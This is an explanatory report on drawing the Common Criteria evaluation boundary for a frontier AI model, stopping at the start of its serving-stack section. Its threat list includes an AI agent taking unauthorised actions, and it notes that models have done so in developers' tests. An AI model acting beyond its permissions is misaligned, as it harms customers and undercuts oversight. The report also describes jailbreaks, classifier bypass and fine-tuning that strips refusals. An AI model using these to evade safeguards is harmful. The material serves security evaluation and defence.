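# Drawing the Target-of-Evaluation Boundary for a Frontier AI System

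## What a target of evaluation is and why its boundary matters

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Governments rely on it when they buy firewalls, routers, operating systems or smart cards that they cannot practically audit themselves. A laboratory examines the product against a written set of claims, a certification body reviews the laboratory's work, and the vendor receives a certificate. The certificate covers only the target of evaluation (TOE), which is whatever lies inside a boundary that the vendor has described in advance.

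The boundary is fairly easy to find on a smart card but harder to find on a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models together with whatever its developer uses to build and run it. The boundary could enclose the file that holds the model, the servers that run it, the filters that screen its answers, the machines that trained it, or the whole company. Each choice would give the certificate a different meaning.

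According to Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands developed the Common Criteria in 1994 to merge the separate American, Canadian and European criteria then in use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard as ISO/IEC 15408. Under a recognition arrangement, member governments accept one another's certificates, so a vendor can sell in many countries after one evaluation. By March 2021 the arrangement had 31 members, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

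### Who does what

The vendor writes the security target, a document that describes the product, defines the TOE boundary, lists threats and assumptions, and sets out the requirements that the vendor claims the product meets. Evaluators always assess the product against its security target, and "nothing more is examined, and nothing less", writes Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited American laboratory, in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations fail.

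The laboratory's staff then follow the vendor's guidance to set up the product in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings the certificate will cover. They run the prescribed tests, look for vulnerabilities and record evidence for every verdict. Their technical report goes to the certification body and stays unpublished. The public gets the security target and a certification report, so a buyer who wants to know what a certificate covers has to read the security target.

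The certification body is traditionally a national scheme, but in the European Union accredited private bodies can now issue certificates under the EU's own version of the system. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* announces one for a file-erasing program. The standard has rules for evaluation but not for certification, so each scheme decides how to review the results and what to publish.

"Certified" therefore means less than most people assume. Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certificates at Masaryk University, told Zorz in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026) that a certified product "meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope that was defined". She added that a certificate describes the past. In her team's 2024 analysis, roughly six in ten of the vulnerabilities they matched to certified products, excluding smart cards, became public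 after the certification date. The figure is based on disclosure dates, so it doesn't measure how many of those flaws a laboratory should have caught, but it does show how quickly a certificate can become outdated.

### Assurance levels and protection profiles

Schemes have two ways of deciding how demanding an evaluation should be. The older way uses evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A level sets how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product, not what the product has to do. Sun and colleagues point out that a product with a higher level may be no more secure for a given purpose than one with a lower level, because the vendors may have claimed different security features. Levels can be compared only when those features are the same.

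*Certified Products*, the public register on the Common Criteria portal, lists only a few products at EAL7+ (the plus sign marks requirements added to the standard package). One is a data diode, a device whose only function is to let network traffic through in one direction. One of the entries for Microsoft's SQL Server 2022, a far larger piece of software, is at EAL2+. The products do different jobs, so these levels don't rank one above the other.

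The newer approach starts from a protection profile, a reusable statement of security needs for a type of product. The American scheme has replaced assurance levels with what the standard calls exact conformance. The security target must take its requirements from the profile and may add none of its own, though the profile can offer options. Every firewall is then evaluated against the same list. The two looser kinds are strict conformance, which requires everything in the profile but allows additions, and demonstrable conformance, which lets a vendor solve the same security problem differently if the solution is equivalent or more restrictive. The standard does not allow partial conformance.

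Profiles help with comparison, and they also limit where a vendor can draw the boundary. Common Criteria (2022), the current free edition of the standard, bars a security target that conforms to a profile from requiring more of the product's surroundings than the profile does. So a conforming vendor cannot declare a function somebody else's responsibility because it is hard to evaluate. A vendor who conforms to no profile is limited only by what the laboratory and the scheme will accept.

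Recognition abroad also depends on protection profiles. The arrangement covers certificates at EAL1 or EAL2 and certificates that conform to a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community has developed. Without such a profile, other members treat a higher-level certificate as EAL2. Certificates stay on the register for five years unless the vendor obtains an extension.

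### What can be a target of evaluation

Common Criteria defines a target of evaluation (TOE) as the "set of software, firmware and/or hardware" that an evaluation examines, together with any accompanying guidance. A TOE may be a whole product, part of a product, several products together, a technology that can never become a product, or some combination of these. The standard's examples range from the cryptographic co-processor inside a chip to a complete local area network with all its terminals, servers and software. Another is a database application without the client software that people normally use to access it.

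The security target must describe the physical and logical scope of the target of evaluation (TOE) as the customer receives it. Everything outside that scope is the operational environment, including any remaining parts of the same product. The boundary also covers the TOE's settings. An operating system may allow thousands of configurations, some of which would break its security claims, so the guidance for the TOE usually permits far fewer than the ordinary manual does. Every configuration the guidance permits must meet the requirements.

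A vendor has reasons both to widen the boundary and to narrow it. According to Patel, if the boundary is too wide, the vendor must give the laboratory design evidence and test access for components it does not control, such as a third-party library bundled with the product, and the evaluation stalls because nobody can produce the documents. The standard's remedy is to put components with no available evidence into the operational environment and to include in the security target the condition that they work as intended. This is convenient, but it can leave parts that customers depend on out of the certificate.

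ISO published a fifth edition of the relevant volume, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026. It keeps the 2022 edition's headings on the TOE, its boundaries and its environment. The changes ISO listed in the draft foreword are mostly corrections and tidier terminology, and none concerns where a boundary may be drawn.

### From assets to requirements

A security target is an argument whose steps come in a fixed order. For example, suppose an operating system runs a company's file server, and a firewall sits between the server and the internet. The operating system is the target of evaluation (TOE), and the firewall is outside it. Common Criteria uses the same pairing to explain its rules, and this example adds the file server as an asset for an attacker to target.

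The argument starts with assets, the things an owner values, which here are the confidential files on the server. A threat is a harmful action that an agent could take against an asset, such as a skilled, paid hacker copying the files remotely. The argument then turns to assumptions, which are statements about the operational environment. The vendor might assume that the company's administrators do not act maliciously and that nobody connects the server directly to an untrusted network. A security target may also contain organisational policies, such as a rule that all government systems follow a national standard for passwords.

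The security problem consists of threats, policies and assumptions. The standard treats it as axiomatic, meaning that the evaluation does not cover how the vendor arrived at it. A laboratory can therefore evaluate a product flawlessly even if the vendor listed the wrong threats. The standard warns that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of the problem definition.

The vendor then outlines a solution as two sets of security objectives, one for the TOE and one for its environment. In the TOE, the operating system must identify and authenticate every user before giving access to files. In the environment, the firewall must let outsiders reach the server only through one file-transfer protocol, and the company must make sure its administrators behave properly. In the security target, the vendor has to show that at least one objective addresses each threat, policy and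 assumption, and that every objective has a reason to be there.

The vendor then translates the TOE's objectives into functional requirements, using a standardised vocabulary so that laboratories can test them and buyers can compare them. For example, one requirement is that the system must successfully authenticate each user before it does anything else on that user's behalf. The parts of the TOE that enforce these requirements are called its security functionality. The environment's objectives stay in ordinary language because nobody will test anything against them.

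Assurance requirements come last and specify how evaluators gain confidence that the TOE meets its functional requirements: which tests they run, which design documents they read, how hard they search for vulnerabilities, and whether they check the physical security of the site where the developer built the product. This effort must suit the threats. The standard's own example of a mismatch is a security target that names a very capable attacker but requires little or no vulnerability analysis.

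Put together, the argument has the form of a conditional:

*If the TOE meets its functional requirements, and the environment meets its objectives, then the threats are countered.*

The evaluators check that the conditional holds, which the standard calls sufficiency, and they check its first premise, the correctness of the TOE. They do not check the second premise. If somebody at the company misconfigures the firewall so that it lets all traffic through, the operating system's certificate remains valid and the conditional remains true, but the files may be open to the world.

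### What the evaluation takes on trust

During an evaluation, evaluators treat assumptions as true and do not test them, so assumptions may concern only the operational environment. A vendor cannot assume anything about the behaviour of the TOE, because the purpose of the evaluation is to test assertions about the TOE. Evaluators review the security target before the product, and Common Criteria expects this review to help expose assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. Deciding what is unrealistic takes judgement, though, and an assumption can be realistic in general but false at a particular customer's site.

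Moving a security function from the TOE into the environment, usually called delegation, turns a tested claim into an assumption of this kind. A function can also move into the TOE. The standard describes how an assumption in a basic profile can become a threat that an add-on module must counter, which brings a previously assumed function inside the boundary.

Common Criteria leaves the operational environment unevaluated for three practical reasons. Its evaluation method suits development and production better than customers' sites, checking every control would cost too much, and another evaluation may already have covered some of the controls. In the example, the company could buy a certified firewall. The standard notes that the firewall's evaluation would be unrelated to the operating system's, so separate certificates for the two do not certify the combination. The company could also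 write penalties for malicious behaviour into the administrators' contracts, which again happens outside the evaluation.

Before relying on a result, the buyer should check that the security problem described in the document matches the real one, that the real environment meets the objectives set for it, and that whoever installs and runs the product follows the evaluated guidance. Under the standard, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance if any of these conditions is not met.

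The remaining rule is that nobody should misrepresent the evaluation of part of a product as the evaluation of the whole. The standard otherwise places almost no restrictions on how a TOE relates to a commercial product. Catalogues of certified products often list the product's name and leave the TOE to the small print, so a listing doesn't prove that anyone evaluated the entire product. Patel notes that a vendor can hold a certificate for a product whose most-used features no evaluator examined. Such a certificate is valid but means little to most of its readers.

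### Five parts of a frontier AI system

Five things could plausibly sit inside the boundary, separately or in combination:

- The weights are the learned numbers that, run by suitable software, produce a model's behaviour. They do nothing by themselves, but anyone who copies them and has the hardware to run them has the model.
- The serving stack is the software and hardware that load the weights and answer users' requests. It decides who can reach the model and by what route.
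- Misuse classifiers are separate models that screen requests or outputs for dangerous content, such as help with building a weapon.
- The training cluster consists of the machines, data and code with which the developer makes the weights. Common Criteria already looks at development sites, though as a source of confidence in the finished product.
- The developer organisation takes in all of the above, plus the staff, offices and procedures around them. People and procedures are not software, firmware or hardware, and other standards exist for assessing systems in operation.

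If the boundary includes the serving stack but excludes the classifiers, the classifiers have the same role as the firewall in the earlier example. The security target can include the claim that they block dangerous requests, the evaluators will assume this is true, and the certificate will still be valid even if the classifiers block nothing.

### Whether anyone has certified a frontier model

No Common Criteria certificate or protection profile for a frontier model had been found by early December 2026. The Common Criteria portal's list, *Protection Profiles*, has 92 entries for chips, smart cards and related devices. In July 2026, it had no profile for an AI model in the categories that run alphabetically from access control to mobility. The register of certified products includes an "AI Cyber Secure SSD", certified in Singapore in 2022 at EAL2+, but this is a storage drive, not an AI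 model.

ISO project 26160, catalogued under *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, would add AI-specific notes to the existing assurance requirements and evaluators' instructions, and would create a new class of functional requirements for AI. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at an early stage and is not yet binding.

A second effort comes from practitioners who wrote a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems in general. The programme of the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome listed their talk, ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), for 1 October 2026. They contrast their approach, which applies vulnerability analysis and conventional penetration testing to the assets specific to an AI system, with evaluations that concentrate on attacking the model itself. That is already a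 choice about where evaluators should focus. The profile is a proposal, and the programme does not present it as certified.

A developer can seek a certificate today even without a profile. Model software fits the definition of a TOE, a security target doesn't need a profile, and the standard lets the security target's author write new requirements where the catalogue has none. But the developer would choose the threats, the boundary and the assumptions with no profile to limit how much protection is left to the environment, and under the recognition rules other countries would treat the certificate as EAL2 at most.

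## Stating the claim, the assets and the threats before drawing the boundary

A developer might want a certificate to show that nobody can steal its model's weights, that nobody has tampered with the model, or that users cannot get dangerous help from it. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A thief can copy a model without changing it. A model with well-guarded weights may contain a flaw that somebody planted through its training data. A user can talk a model into explaining how to make a weapon without stealing or altering it.

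The claims need different boundaries. A claim about theft has to cover every place where a usable copy of the weights exists. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation. A claim about tampering also has to cover data and code that existed before the weights did. A claim about dangerous help has to cover the classifiers and every route by which a request can reach the model, but the locks on the training cluster are of little relevance. If a developer draws the boundary before choosing a claim, it can only make claims that fit that boundary.

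The evaluation method does not correct a badly chosen claim, because evaluators take the security problem as given. A developer could list only threats of theft, pass a flawlessly conducted evaluation, and show the certificate to a government worried about bioweapons, which the evaluation did not cover.

Under Common Criteria, countering a threat can mean making an attack less likely to succeed, requiring more expertise from the attacker, or detecting the attack in time to respond. Even insuring the asset counts as mitigation. A certificate can therefore support, at most, the claim that an attacker of a stated strength could not steal the weights under stated conditions, not the unqualified claim that "the weights cannot be stolen".

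### Eight threats to a frontier model

A developer writing a security target for a frontier model has no protection profile to take its threats from. These eight cover the main ways in which the three claims could fail, plus one danger that none of the claims mentions:

- T1: An outsider steals the weights, for example by breaking into the network or the building.
- T2: An insider steals the weights. Insiders include contractors as well as employees.
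- T3: A customer reproduces the model through its application programming interface (API), the channel through which other companies' software sends it requests.
- T4: Somebody alters the data, code or weights before release.
- T5: A user gets dangerous help despite the safeguards.
- T6: An attacker takes over the serving software or hardware.
- T7: A route to the model bypasses the classifiers, such as a test interface that nobody connected to them.
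- T8: The model, working as an agent (carrying out tasks with tools and little supervision), takes unauthorised actions itself.

T1, T2 and T3 would defeat the claim about theft, T4 the claim about tampering, and T5 and T7 the claim about dangerous help. T6 could defeat all three, because an attacker who controls the servers may be able to copy the weights, replace them or switch off the classifiers.

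The asset for T5 is hard to name because the people who would be hurt are outside the system. A developer could treat the service's safe behaviour as the asset. It could also write the claim as an organisational policy, such as a rule that the service must refuse to help anyone build a weapon.

T8 needs its own entry because a model could delete a customer's files even if its weights were secret and unaltered and the customer had asked for nothing dangerous. Models have already taken unauthorised actions in developers' own tests. The standard's terms can cover this threat, as its examples of threat agents include computer processes and accidents. But if the model is inside the boundary, the developer cannot assume that it will stay within its permissions, because the standard allows assumptions only about the operational environment.

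### What RAND's studies cover

RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They also reviewed the literature and later held workshops with experts.

The researchers first sorted attackers into five categories, from least to most resourced. They then compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine groups, which range from running unauthorised code to recruiting or blackmailing staff. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public.

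Next, the experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each category of attacker was to succeed with each method. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. A defence against a method then went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. The researchers adjusted the levels in further rounds of discussion.

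| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying the weights harder |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
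| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, which differed most about the top levels. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024 and did not offer its levels as a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres.

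The study covers T1 at every level but T2 only from SL3 upwards, because SL2 excludes insiders. It covers T3 as two methods, extraction (working out the weights from the model's answers) and distillation (training a new model on those answers). Experts' views on extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers had already recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary API access.

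T4 and T6 count only as steps towards theft. For example, RAND included attacks on suppliers of machine-learning software but left out the poisoning of training data. T5 is out of scope. One SL3 measure, avoiding interactions with the model that bypass monitoring, looks like a defence against T7, but its purpose is to protect the weights. T8 is missing, and the closest listed method is manipulating a model into running code. Reaching SL5 would therefore show little about whether a developer's training data was clean or its classifiers worked.

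RAND has since added another asset, algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how developers use to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 experts, identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five insight security levels. These are in addition to the weight levels, and a company may aim for a different level for each asset, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

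None of the eight threats covers the theft of know-how, so a developer that wants to claim protection for it needs to add a threat to the list. Know-how would also be hard to put inside the boundary, because a TOE consists of software, firmware and hardware and cannot include what a researcher remembers. A good idea can leak in a short conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting how many people know the whole of it. The new study is also about secrecy and considers tampering only where it affects secrecy.

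In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) asked who would set and enforce security standards for developers. Besides self-regulation, they outlined three regimes: government-enforced standards, authorisation for federal use, and certification by an industry consortium. Government-enforced standards would need new legislation and would aim to prevent "theft, misuse, or compromise", a much wider claim than that of the weight study. A regulator could not use RAND's weight levels alone to show that developers met this claim.

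### How strong an attacker the evaluation considers

An evaluation also has to fix how strong an attacker the product must resist. The measure for this is attack potential, a points system that evaluators apply to each attack they think might work. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has them add up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
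|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not exploitable |
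| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total gives a rating. The security target specifies one of five grades of vulnerability analysis, and whether a successful attack fails the product depends on that grade.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Grades at which the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 to 5 |
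| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

According to the methodology, these values are not mathematically proven, and certification bodies may adjust them for a particular type of technology. Motivation receives no points, although highly motivated attackers are likely to acquire whatever expertise and equipment they need.

Many evaluations assume an attacker at the bottom of the scale. Patel notes that those based on a protection profile consider an attacker of basic potential, with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, whereas buyers tend to imagine skilled people spending weeks trying to break the product. Even a higher grade does not rule out vulnerabilities. Researchers found one, called ROCA, in chips whose evaluations had claimed resistance to high attack potential.

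The top of the scale is a particular problem for frontier models. An attack that takes one expert more than six months scores 19 + 6 = 25 on those two factors alone. The product would pass at every grade even if that attack succeeded completely. The states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop have enough time and expertise for many such attacks. RAND also points out that states build tools once and use them repeatedly, so each new attack takes them far less effort than the first. An evaluator who counted the full development time would overestimate how hard the attack was for such a state.

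### Rating one theft

Suppose that the weights are decrypted in a server's memory while the model is running. A thief poses as a maintenance technician, opens the machine and attaches a device that copies them. This is a case of T1, and an evaluator might rate it as follows:

| Factor | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two months, mostly preparation | 7 |
| Expertise | One hardware expert | 6 |
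| Knowledge | Server plans that contractors see under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Less than a day at one machine | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised copying hardware that the thief can buy | 4 |
| Total | High | 21 |

The product fails if the security target specifies grade 5. Common Criteria uses a 21-point attack as its own example of such a failure. The product passes at the four lower grades, and the evaluators list the attack as a residual vulnerability in their unpublished technical report.

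The rating can change even if the servers don't. If somebody published a tool that let a proficient technician carry out the attack after a month's preparation, the time would score 4 and the expertise 3. The total would fall to 15, which is Moderate, and the product would fail at grade 4 as well.

Misuse gets a very different score. Suppose a user finds a working jailbreak online, meaning a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards. The attack takes less than a day and needs no expertise, inside knowledge, special access or unusual equipment, so it scores 0. If the security target required the service to withhold dangerous help, the product would fail at every grade because of this one prompt. That gives a developer a strong reason to leave T5 off its list of threats or the classifiers outside the boundary.

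T8 fits the table poorly. The levels of expertise describe people, and a model that already works inside the developer's systems may need no window of opportunity.

### How an assumption removes an attack

Now suppose that the same security target assumes that only authorised staff can enter the server room. The false technician's window of opportunity becomes "none". That entry has no number because it means that other measures in the operational environment have made the attack unexploitable. The evaluators record their reason and need not consider the attack further. The methodology gives almost the same example: restricting physical access to authorised users may make a tampering vulnerability unexploitable.

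The analysis now excludes the 21-point theft at every grade, although nobody has examined the door, the guards or the checks on contractors' badges. Penetration testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because evaluators are supposed to make sure that their test environment meets the relevant objectives for the operational environment, so they test the product as if the assumption were true.

A single assumption can exclude many attacks. RAND lists seven methods of unauthorised physical access, from leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will find it to an armed break-in, and an assumption about the server room would exclude several of them. It would not exclude attacks over the network, where a model that serves customers through an API has to be reachable, or theft of the weights by a genuine technician (T2). But security targets often need to address staff as well, and assuming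 that everyone with access is trustworthy would exclude much of T2 too.

Allowing such assumptions makes sense for most products. A company that sells firewalls does not control its customers' buildings, and the customer can read the security target and check its own locks. But when a developer hosts its own model, the server room belongs to the developer or its cloud provider. The developer is then making assumptions about premises that it runs or pays for, and its customers usually have no way to check them.

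## Certifying the weights file

The narrowest boundary a developer could draw encloses only the weights file. The servers, the software that runs the model and the staff who handle it become part of the operational environment. This boundary is easy to describe, because a file has exact contents that stay the same until somebody changes them. Whether a file of numbers can be a TOE is less obvious.

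### Asset or TOE

A TOE consists of software, firmware or hardware, so the weights would have to count as software. The main objection is that the file has no security functionality of its own, because a separate program, the runtime, has to load the weights and do the arithmetic.

On this view, the weights are an asset. Common Criteria gives the contents of a file or a server as an example of an asset. The developer should then include whatever guards the file, such as the access controls, inside the boundary and treat the weights as what they protect. The machine-learning profile presented at ICCC is closer to this view because it focuses on assets.

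A weights file does nothing while it sits on a disk, but neither does an ordinary program, and the standard lists a binary file ready for download among the forms a software TOE can take. The weights can also implement a requirement that no other part of the system implements. Suppose the model is required to refuse to help anyone build a weapon. The developer trained that refusal into the weights. The runtime has no code for refusing, and it would run a model that answered in the same way.

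The weights file is the asset when a claim is about theft, but it seems better to treat it as part of the TOE when the claim is about trained behaviour. Including it creates a problem for the laboratory in more demanding evaluations, which involve inspecting the product's implementation. For most software, that means reading source code. Evaluators can't read billions of learned numbers that way, so they would have to rely almost entirely on testing. ISO warns in the 2026 edition of the standard that applying it to inappropriate products or irrelevant properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

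Huawei has already drawn a boundary close to a model. Its *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) covers a framework, which is a library for training and running models. According to the certificate database sec-certs, the Dutch scheme issued the certificate, which runs until April 2029. The evaluated functions attack image-recognition models and harden them against attack, but the evaluation does not cover "the individual models themselves". A weights-only certificate would put the model inside the boundary and the framework outside.

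### Identity and integrity

The simplest claim to certify about a weights file is its identity, meaning that it is the same file that was evaluated. A cryptographic hash can support this claim. It is a short value computed from a file's contents, and if the algorithm is modern and sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Huawei prints a hash for each of MindSpore's eight software packages so that customers can check that they have downloaded the evaluated version. A developer could do the same for its weights.

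A hash shows that two files are the same but not who published them. For that, the developer needs a digital signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, and Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out how to use signatures in practice. The process works roughly like this:

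1. The developer gathers the files that make up the release: the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.
2. A signing program computes a hash for each file. For extremely large models it can hash portions of a file separately.
3. The program lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the whole manifest with a private key that only the developer should hold.
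4. The recipient decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature with the matching public key.
5. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, the check fails.

The recipient should check the signature as soon as the files arrive and again just before loading them into memory. A successful check shows that nobody changed the files between signing and checking, but not that they were intact when signed. If an employee altered the weights the day before signing, the developer's signature would cover the altered version and every later check would succeed. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, and adding another signature at publication. Signing early still cannot detect poisoned training data.

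The signature also protects only the files on the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that many publishers sign the weights but not the templates and settings that shape the model's inputs, so an attacker can change those instead. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack the paper describes. A boundary around the weights alone would likewise leave the templates and settings out of the certificate.

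Claiming integrity for a weights file is also difficult because the software that checks the file is outside the boundary. The security target would have to assume that whoever loads the weights verifies them first, which is not a safe assumption. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and IBM offers signatures as an experimental feature, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcement on the serving side as still manual.

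### The file that people actually run

Many people run a quantised version of a model rather than the file the developer signed. A quantised version stores each number with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and somebody other than the developer has usually made it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantised files in one popular format on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the quantised file exactly from its source.

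Some of the files can be recreated exactly if enough details are known. For four collections that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, one about the compiler and one about how the publisher had quantised each part of the model, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

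The person who made the quantised file could also sign it, but the signature would only establish where the file came from. Liu and Tsai note that somebody who had inserted a hidden flaw could also produce a valid signature. A certificate for the original weights therefore doesn't cover the quantised version, which has different contents, a different hash and possibly different behaviour. A developer that serves a quantised model to its own customers would have to include that version in the boundary.

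### Behaviour under a named runtime

The runtime, its settings and any standing instructions to the model can all affect its answers. If the security target makes claims about the model's behaviour, it would therefore have to fix these as well as the weights file, either as part of the evaluated configuration or as conditions on the environment.

Huawei had to write new requirements for this kind of claim because the standard's catalogue had none. Each one specifies a type of model, a set of test images, an attack and the attack's settings. In one case, an image-recognition model classified about 94.9% of images correctly before the attack, which alters images in ways people barely notice. The attack reduced its accuracy to zero. After hardening, the model classified 43.6% of the altered images correctly. Under the requirement, any result above 34.8%, which is four-fifths of Huawei's own,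 counts as effective. The claim is precise and a laboratory can test it, but a buyer who read only that the product defends against such attacks might not expect it to get more than half of the altered images wrong.

A frontier developer could write a similar requirement, such as refusing at least 98% of the requests on a fixed list. Evaluators could test this, and one working jailbreak would not necessarily make the product fail, as it would if the requirement were never to give dangerous help. But the refusal rate would be weak evidence of how the model responds to a user who keeps rewording a refused request.

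The claim also depends on a runtime that the evaluators would not examine. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) observes that current checks cover only the model, although a compromised software library or hardware driver can also affect its integrity. Customers of a hosted model also never see the file, and Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs individual answers to tie them to a particular model version. Customers would therefore have to trust that the certified file had produced the answers they received.

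### Why the file cannot keep itself secret

A file cannot prevent anyone from copying it. Hashes and signatures don't help, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original and its signature is still valid. The storage system, the network and the people with access have to keep the weights secret, and all of them are outside this boundary.

Encrypting the stored weights file, known as encryption at rest, makes it unusable to a thief who takes a disk or backup, or to an employee with access to the storage, unless they also have the key. The developer could put the encrypted file inside the boundary and claim that nobody can read it without the key. That claim would depend on whoever looks after the key and on the encryption algorithm, whose inherent strength is outside the standard's scope. The developer would then need to protect the key, which is much smaller than the weights and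 easier to steal unnoticed.

The developer also has to decrypt the weights to use them, unless special hardware protects them while the model runs. The false technician in the earlier example copied them from a running server's memory, so encrypting the stored file would not have changed the score of that attack. It also would not stop a customer from reproducing the model through its API.

### Openly released weights

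When a developer publishes its weights, theft stops being a threat, but tampering by impostors becomes more important. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list among the risks to users of open models that someone may replace a model with a malicious one, and say that attackers have already exploited some of these risks. Hashes and signatures help honest users check that their download is genuine.

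Claims about misuse are much harder to support, because the user chooses the runtime, can leave out every classifier and can train the model further. In the operating-system example, the company's administrators controlled the environment and the attacker was somebody else. With open weights, the attacker may also be the administrator, so assuming that users will not modify the weights would mean relying on the attacker to cooperate.

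How much this matters depends on how well a model's trained safeguards survive further training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. To ensure the tampered models were still capable, it counted only versions whose results on a general knowledge and reasoning test had fallen by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

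These were small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (learned numbers). Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone offered no obvious protection. Further training on harmless data also raised the scores, so a customer could accidentally weaken the safeguards while adapting the model to an ordinary task.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models and found none that withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They also cite a review which found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training or more, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. That gap is a good argument for independent evaluation, wherever the boundary is drawn.

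*TamperBench* focused on models that know how to do something harmful but refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filtered dangerous biological information out of the training data, so that the model had less to reveal. The resulting models appeared to resist more hostile training than earlier studies had tried, although differences between the experiments make the comparison rough. A developer could use this approach to make a limited claim that the model still lacks certain knowledge after a stated amount of further training. Evaluators could test that claim, and it would not depend on the user's good behaviour. However, it would cover only the filtered subject, and a user might supply the missing information from elsewhere.

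Suppose a product made the broader claim that it withstands attempts to remove the model's refusals, and that removing them takes a proficient person up to a week and some specialised equipment. Under the points system, the attack scores 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment. It scores nothing for knowledge or opportunity, because the weights are public and the attacker has unlimited access. The total of 8 is rated Basic, so the product would fail at every grade.

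### How this boundary treats the eight threats

| Threat | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Theft by an outsider | Assumed away | The storage and network have to protect the file |
| T2: Theft by an insider | Assumed away | The developer has to control access to the file and any key |
| T3: Copying through the API | Left out | The attacker never needs the file |
| T4: Tampering before release | Claimed in part | A signature exposes later changes if somebody checks it, but not earlier ones |
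| T5: Dangerous help | Claimed in part | Evaluators can test refusals under a named runtime |
| T6: Takeover of the servers | Assumed away | The claimed behaviour depends on an honest runtime |
| T7: Bypassing the classifiers | Left out | The boundary contains no classifiers |
| T8: Unauthorised actions by the model | Claimed in part or left out | Training can discourage such actions, but other software controls the model's access to tools |

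Publishing the weights largely removes threats T1 to T3, but T8 remains whether the model is open or hosted. The developer cannot assume T8 away, so it has to either write a requirement that evaluators can test or leave T8 out of the security target, where a careful buyer could at least notice the omission.

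## Certifying the inference serving stack

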